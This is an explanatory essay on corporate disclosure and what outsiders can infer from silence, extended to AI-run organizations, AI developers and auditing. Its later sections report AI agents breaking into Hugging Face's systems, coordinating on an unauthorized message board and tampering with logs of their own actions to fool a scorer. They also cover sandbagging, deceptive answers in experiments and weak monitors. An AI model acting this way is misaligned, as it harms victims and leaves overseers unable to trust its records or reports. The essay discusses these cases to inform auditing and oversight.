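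The November proposal would cut the number of executives whose pay a company reports from at least five to two in most cases. It would also raise the reporting threshold for an executive's perks from $10,000 to $150,000 (SEC, 2026). A written description would replace the table of what executives would receive if they left or the company changed hands (Goodwin, *SEC Releases Highly Anticipated Proposal To Reform Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements*, 2026). Atkins says the current rule has become bloated.

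But small perks can be informative. David Yermack (2006) found that companies that disclosed their chief executive's personal use of company planes underperformed the market by more than 4% a year, far more than the flights cost. Under the new threshold, investors could infer from a compliant company's silence that its perks were below $150,000 per executive, but not whether they were zero or $149,000. They would learn almost nothing from silence about the third to fifth executives, because nearly every company would be silent about them.

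### Choosing the trigger, the check and the default

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to enforce, because everyone can see when a report is missing. A US company that misses the deadline for a quarterly report has to file a notice by the next business day explaining why. If the duty begins only once the company makes a judgment, as under the breach rule, the company can delay making it. Size thresholds are simple too, but they give a company a reason to stay just below them. Ewens and colleagues used this behavior to estimate what the rules cost.

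Who checks a report should depend on how the report could be wrong. An accountant's quarterly review is less thorough than an audit, but it can catch errors before the year ends, and the SEC acknowledges that fewer reviews could delay their discovery. Where forgery is the main concern, confirming information with its source is better than reviewing the company's own documents again. The European results suggest that a new disclosure duty should come with money for enforcement.

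The rule also has to define what silence means. If companies report only when something goes wrong, a regulator can't tell an uneventful quarter from a hidden hazard. It could require a signed statement each quarter that the company knows of no unreported hazard. A company hiding one would then have to lie, which is easier to punish than silence. The statement also matters to US shareholders because the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that they can't sue over pure silence under a central part of the main antifraud rule, even if another rule required the company to disclose the information. They have to point to a statement that the omission made misleading, though the SEC can still act on the silence.

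A regulator can also set the silence price directly. Importers covered by the European Union's carbon border charge can use default values when they can't document a product's actual emissions, and the EU adds a mark-up to those values. This gives importers of cleaner products a reason to document their emissions. But the default has to be harsh. In the five-grade example, if a regulator assigned grade 3 to every silent company, companies in grades 1 and 2 would never disclose, because a fixed default doesn't fall when better companies disclose, as the price investors pay for silent companies does.

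## What outsiders could know about an organization run by AI systems

In an AI-run organization, AI systems make the main decisions, including what to record and report. No large organization works this way yet, and the nearest examples are small. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes one from December 2025, in which about 70 people working with Anthropic spent a week letting AI agents buy and sell things for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. The evidence therefore comes mostly from AI developers, which people still run, and from tests of individual agents.

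Outsiders can treat the silence of an organization run by AI systems as bad news only under the conditions that apply to any company. The conditions that could change most are whether the organization has the information, whether its evidence is genuine, and whether outsiders know how it wants to be judged.

### Whether the organization has the information

Managers settle many things in conversations that nobody writes down. AI agents work largely through text, which software can save automatically and another AI system can search in minutes. An organization with complete logs would find it hard to claim ignorance. It could also test its own agents cheaply, so cost would be a weaker excuse for skipping a test.

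But the organization might also decide what to save. It could delete messages after a day, leave some channels unlogged, or avoid any test whose result a court could later demand. Outsiders then can't be sure that a record exists, so an organization with bad records can pass for one that kept none.

We can reuse the formula for companies that may know nothing. Suppose an organization may have a record of how often its agents break their instructions, which we score anywhere from 0 (terrible) to 100 (excellent). Let q be the chance that it has no such record.

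| Chance that no record exists | Scores an organization would hide | Organizations that stay silent | Silent organizations that are hiding a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 25% | Below 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | Below 44 | 80% | 20% |

An organization with a score of 30 publishes it in the first case, because outsiders would assume a score of only 9 if it stayed silent. In the other two cases it stays silent, and outsiders assume 33 or 44.

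More doubt can mean that fewer organizations hide something. In the third case, 16% of all organizations hide a record, compared with 25% in the second, because fewer have one to hide. But those that do have one can hide almost any score in the lower half of the scale.

An auditor could therefore help outsiders by confirming that a record exists, without publishing it. If this cut outsiders' doubt that the record exists from 25% to 1%, organizations with scores between 9 and 33 would start to publish their scores. A law requiring organizations to keep certain logs would have a similar effect, even if the logs stayed confidential.

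An organization can also have a record without knowing what is in it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators later found that 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and that 700 of them had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had built the board on one of OpenAI's file-sharing systems, yet OpenAI did not realize what they had done until a week after the attack.

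In the theory, a company either has information or doesn't, but OpenAI had information it hadn't read. If software can easily search an organization's logs, a regulator could reasonably treat the organization as knowing whatever they contain. That would give the organization a reason to keep fewer logs, so the regulator would also need to specify which logs it must keep.

### Whether the records are genuine

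Software can make it hard to change a record without detection. In one kind of tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every code that follows. If the organization sends the latest code to an outside body every hour, that body can detect any later rewriting.

Such a log shows that nobody has changed an entry since the organization sent the code, but the entry may have been false from the start. It would have preserved Parmalat's forged bank letter without revealing the forgery. The log also can't show what the organization never logged.

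It therefore matters who writes the entries. METR and Redwood Research, the two research groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request, told Fortune that the agents' work included "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions". The agents were trying to fool an automated scoring system, and there is no suggestion that they meant to mislead investors or the public. Even so, an auditor shouldn't rely on records that an AI system can write or edit about itself. Records from separate monitoring software are better if the system can't alter them, and records from the other party to a transaction, such as a bank or a customer, are better still.

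Outsiders can rerun an AI system's decisions, which they can't do with a manager's. Suppose an auditor gives a system 300 randomly chosen cases and it breaks no rules. If its true violation rate were 1% or more, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a violation.

This works only if the auditor tests the version that the organization uses, and if the system behaves the same way in the test as it does at work. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests. The auditor also needs enough access to the system. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) summarizes Stanford University's annual review, which found that many developers offer their models only through an online interface and that few publish their training code. Both practices make it harder for outsiders to reproduce a developer's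 results.

### Whether the organization wants to look capable

An AI-run organization might want to look less capable than it is if a high score would bring stricter rules, a delayed launch or a shutdown. It could then stay silent to hide a high score, as managers who want their company to look weak could do to hide good results.

An AI system can prove that it can solve a problem by solving it, but failing doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because it may have deliberately underperformed. AI researchers call this sandbagging.

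Suppose systems' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each system can prove only that it reaches a certain level. A system that wants to look weak has nothing useful to show, because if it proves that it reaches level 10, so could every system above 10. All such systems therefore stay silent, and a regulator can only assume the average of 50. Their silence doesn't unravel, even though every system knows its own ability and proof takes no money or effort.

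The regulator itself then has to look for hidden ability. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform badly unless a prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. A regulator could use this method if the developer let it train a copy of the model. But the researchers had trained these models to underperform, and a system that did so for its own reasons might be harder to retrain.

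A regulator can also compare what an organization tells different audiences. If the organization tells customers that its system can do a month of engineering work unaided, but tells the regulator that the system fails simple engineering tests, at least one of the statements needs explaining. The work delivered to customers is probably the better evidence, since the organization would lose money by underperforming there.

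### Who spoke first after the Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion is a well-documented example of a developer having to disclose harm its AI systems had caused. The dates below come from Forlini and from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
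| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 3 |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | 4 |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 6 |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face | 7 |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 8 |
| July 29 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed account | 16 |
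| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | 44 |

The victim was the first to discover and disclose the incident, although it didn't yet know who was responsible. OpenAI went public a day after it found out, much faster than the average of 49 days in Audit Analytics' study of listed companies.

But OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so the truth might well have come out anyway. We can therefore infer little from this case about what a developer would do if its agents broke into a company that hadn't noticed.

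OpenAI also needed help from the victim, Hugging Face, to understand its own records. OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). An AI-run organization with enormous logs could likewise learn of a problem from its customers or victims before finding it itself.

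Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyze the attack, but their safety filters blocked the work, so it used a model that it could run on its own computers. Anyone who has to check an AI-run organization should have tools that don't depend on that organization or on companies with similar interests.

OpenAI's first statement did not say what data its agents had accessed or for how long. Its August report covered much more and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But the report left out the instructions researchers had given the agents, which Forlini considers an important omission.

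The outside investigation was also limited. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. Outsiders therefore have an independent account of the attack but have to rely mainly on OpenAI for the earlier warning signs. A regulator reading an outside report should check who chose the period and documents it covers.

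Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's announcement came on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's. It covered three organizations and tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so the earliest intrusion may have gone unreported for three months.

There are two likely explanations for why these announcements came so close together. The developers may have already known about these intrusions and found them easier to admit after OpenAI had gone first. Or OpenAI's announcement may have prompted them to search their own logs. An auditor could find out which is true by checking when someone at each company first flagged the transcripts.

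### What AI agents reveal in experiments

The experiments described here test parts of unraveling, such as whether AI agents conceal information and how they react to what others show them, but none directly tests whether unraveling happens between AI agents.

In the board game The Chameleon, every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if it escapes the vote or guesses the word, so the other players have to show each other that they know the word without giving it away. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that players who knew the word tended to reveal too much and lose when the chameleon guessed it. An organization whose agents made this mistake would have trouble keeping secrets, though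 newer models may be better at the game.

Agents may also conceal information more when doing so can mislead someone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) used a scenario in which an agent trades shares after receiving a tip about an unannounced merger, then has to say whether it had received such information. In some cases the agent's manager already knew about the tip and in others the manager didn't, but the agent's payoff was the same. When the manager didn't know, preference for the false answer was 33 percentage points higher for one model, Gemma, and 13 points higher for another, Qwen.

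The size of this effect depended partly on how the researchers framed the question, and the agent was choosing whether to lie, not whether to stay silent. The result still suggests that auditors could include some questions whose answers they secretly know, and trust the agent's other answers less if it gets these wrong.

AI systems will also be part of the audience for disclosures. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave models evidence from historical criminal trials in London and asked them whether the defendant was guilty. Large models changed their estimates roughly as probability theory requires, while smaller ones were less consistent. But the researchers eventually showed the models all the evidence, in a fixed order, so the task did not require inferring what the prosecution was leaving out.

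Unverifiable statements can also strongly influence small language models. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small models play repeated games against each other. Without communication, players changed their move from one round to the next 64% of the time. When they could first send each other non-binding messages, this fell to 19%. The messages often helped the players cooperate, so reacting to them wasn't necessarily a mistake. But an investor who uses a small model to read company reports should check whether unsupported promises change its conclusions.

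Erdogan and colleagues had ten models trade and bargain, and varied how much each agent knew about what the others were willing to pay or accept. In one type of auction, three buyers and three sellers each named a price. When agents knew only how the others ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95% of the possible gains from trade. When they knew everyone's exact values, its share fell to 64%, because buyers offered too little or sellers asked too much.

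More information sometimes helped. When two agents exchanged goods, exact information raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72% to 86% of the maximum but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98% to 91%. An agent that won't reveal its customer's highest price may therefore be protecting the customer, like the software buyer with only one supplier, so its silence isn't a sign of bad news about the organization.

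Researchers could test unraveling directly by having AI agents play Jin and colleagues' secret-number game. The researchers would need to disguise the game and change its payoffs, because the theory is probably in the agents' training data, and the agents might repeat the textbook answer without being able to apply the theory elsewhere.

### Agents that disclose on conditions

An organization may keep quiet about good news because the other side could misuse what it learns. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the problem that nobody can credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that could solve this by reading each other's programs before they reveal anything.

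Their example is two countries disputing territory. Country 2 may be strong or weak, and it could prove its strength by letting in inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defenses, which country 1 could attack.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war lowers each side's payoff by 10. Country 2 wins a war 60% of the time if it is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong. Country 1 does best by offering 10, which only a weak country 2 accepts, so there is a war whenever country 2 is strong. Suppose also that a surprise attack on the weak point would mean a gain of 15 for country 1 and a loss of 30 for country 2.

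| If country 2 is strong | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals nothing and they fight | 30 | 50 |
| It lets in inspectors, gets an offer of 50 and is then attacked | 65 | 20 |
| They agree in advance on a 40–60 split and no attack | 40 | 60 |

If country 2 is strong, it would rather fight than let in the inspectors, so unraveling fails even though country 2 certainly has proof and providing it is free. Both countries would be better off with the third outcome than with war, but country 2 needs to know that country 1 will keep the agreement.

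In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side lets a program make its decisions, and each program can read the other. Country 2's program lets in the inspectors only if country 1's program is bound to offer 60 and not to attack. Otherwise it reveals nothing and fights. They prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could get if the other side tried to punish it. These outcomes include the efficient ones, in which neither side could do better without the other doing worse. The proof doesn't show which of these outcomes the two sides would choose.

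The programs could each wait for the other's decision and never reach one. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having the programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, using a shared random signal so that they do so at the same time. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most about 2% of the largest possible payoff if the probability is 1%, and at most about 11% if it is 5%.

The model requires each side to verify that the program it has read is the one that will run. Reading a program could also reveal the private information its owner was trying to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed system that erases everything if a copy tries to take out information the other side refused to share. They also point out that separately trained agents may not be able to understand each other's commitments, and that when they wrote, neither AI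 systems nor human institutions had the abilities the model requires. Reading code doesn't guarantee honesty. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents that could inspect each other's programs both cooperated and deceived.

If such agreements become practical, organizations may share more with each other without disclosing more to the public. Two AI-run companies could warn each other about a defect in a part they both use, on condition that neither tells customers. Customers couldn't infer anything from either company's silence by comparing the two, because both would be silent. A regulator could ask for a list of what each company had disclosed, to whom and on what conditions. It could also make conditional promises of its own, for example to use a company's safety data only for safety decisions.

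### How well outsiders can check AI developers

AI developers already disclose less than outsiders want. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 questions about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall partly reflects a change in method. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 index used new questions, and the index also covered some new companies. Individual cases are clearer evidence. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it had used for training, which showed that it could measure them, but it did not publish these figures in 2025.

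A low score doesn't necessarily mean a company has bad news. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so effort explains some of the difference. The three most open companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may be more likely than consumers to insist on answers before they buy. Five of the largest developers scored near the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have no reason to aim for a high one.

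Developers were least open about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models. They published more about how they tested their models, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a high score could mean that the questions were in the training data.

Legal duties haven't given outsiders full information about training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data they used. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March 2026 that developers including OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. Of the five summaries it reviewed from other developers, four met the requirements.

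Small teams produced some of those summaries, so the leading developers can't easily claim that preparing one is too expensive. But publishing one could lead copyright holders to sue and competitors to copy their methods. Enforcement was also weak at the time. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could not start fining developers who broke the duty until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

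Companies can change voluntary promises before outsiders can check them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave no developer more than a C+ for safety. Its reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A customer or regulator can save each version of a developer's safety policy and compare it with the next, as investors can with annual reports. Dropping a commitment just before a model would have broken it is much more suspicious than replacing one after explaining why.

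California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. It does not require an outside audit. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It isn't obvious that the Hugging Face intrusion met either test. The reports also go to the state rather than the public, so customers can infer very little from the absence of a public report.

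Evaluators who work inside a developer could learn much more than those who see only published results, because they could look at failed tests, canceled studies and internal warnings. But their independence depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they need permission to publish. If the developer can veto their report, their silence is as ambiguous as the company's own, since they may have found nothing or may not be free to say what they found. An agreement that lets them say publicly when the developer has refused them access would help outsiders tell which is true.

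Evaluators will also need AI help, because nobody can read millions of agent transcripts. The developer may offer its own model, but that model could miss the same problems as the systems it checks. If agents break a rule in 2% of transcripts and the developer's model detects only half of these cases, the developer would honestly report a rate of 1%.

An evaluator could catch this error by having people read 2,000 transcripts chosen at random. They would find about 40 violations, while the developer's figure implies about 20, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The evaluator has to choose the transcripts herself and confirm that the log is complete, because the developer could otherwise leave out the worst ones.
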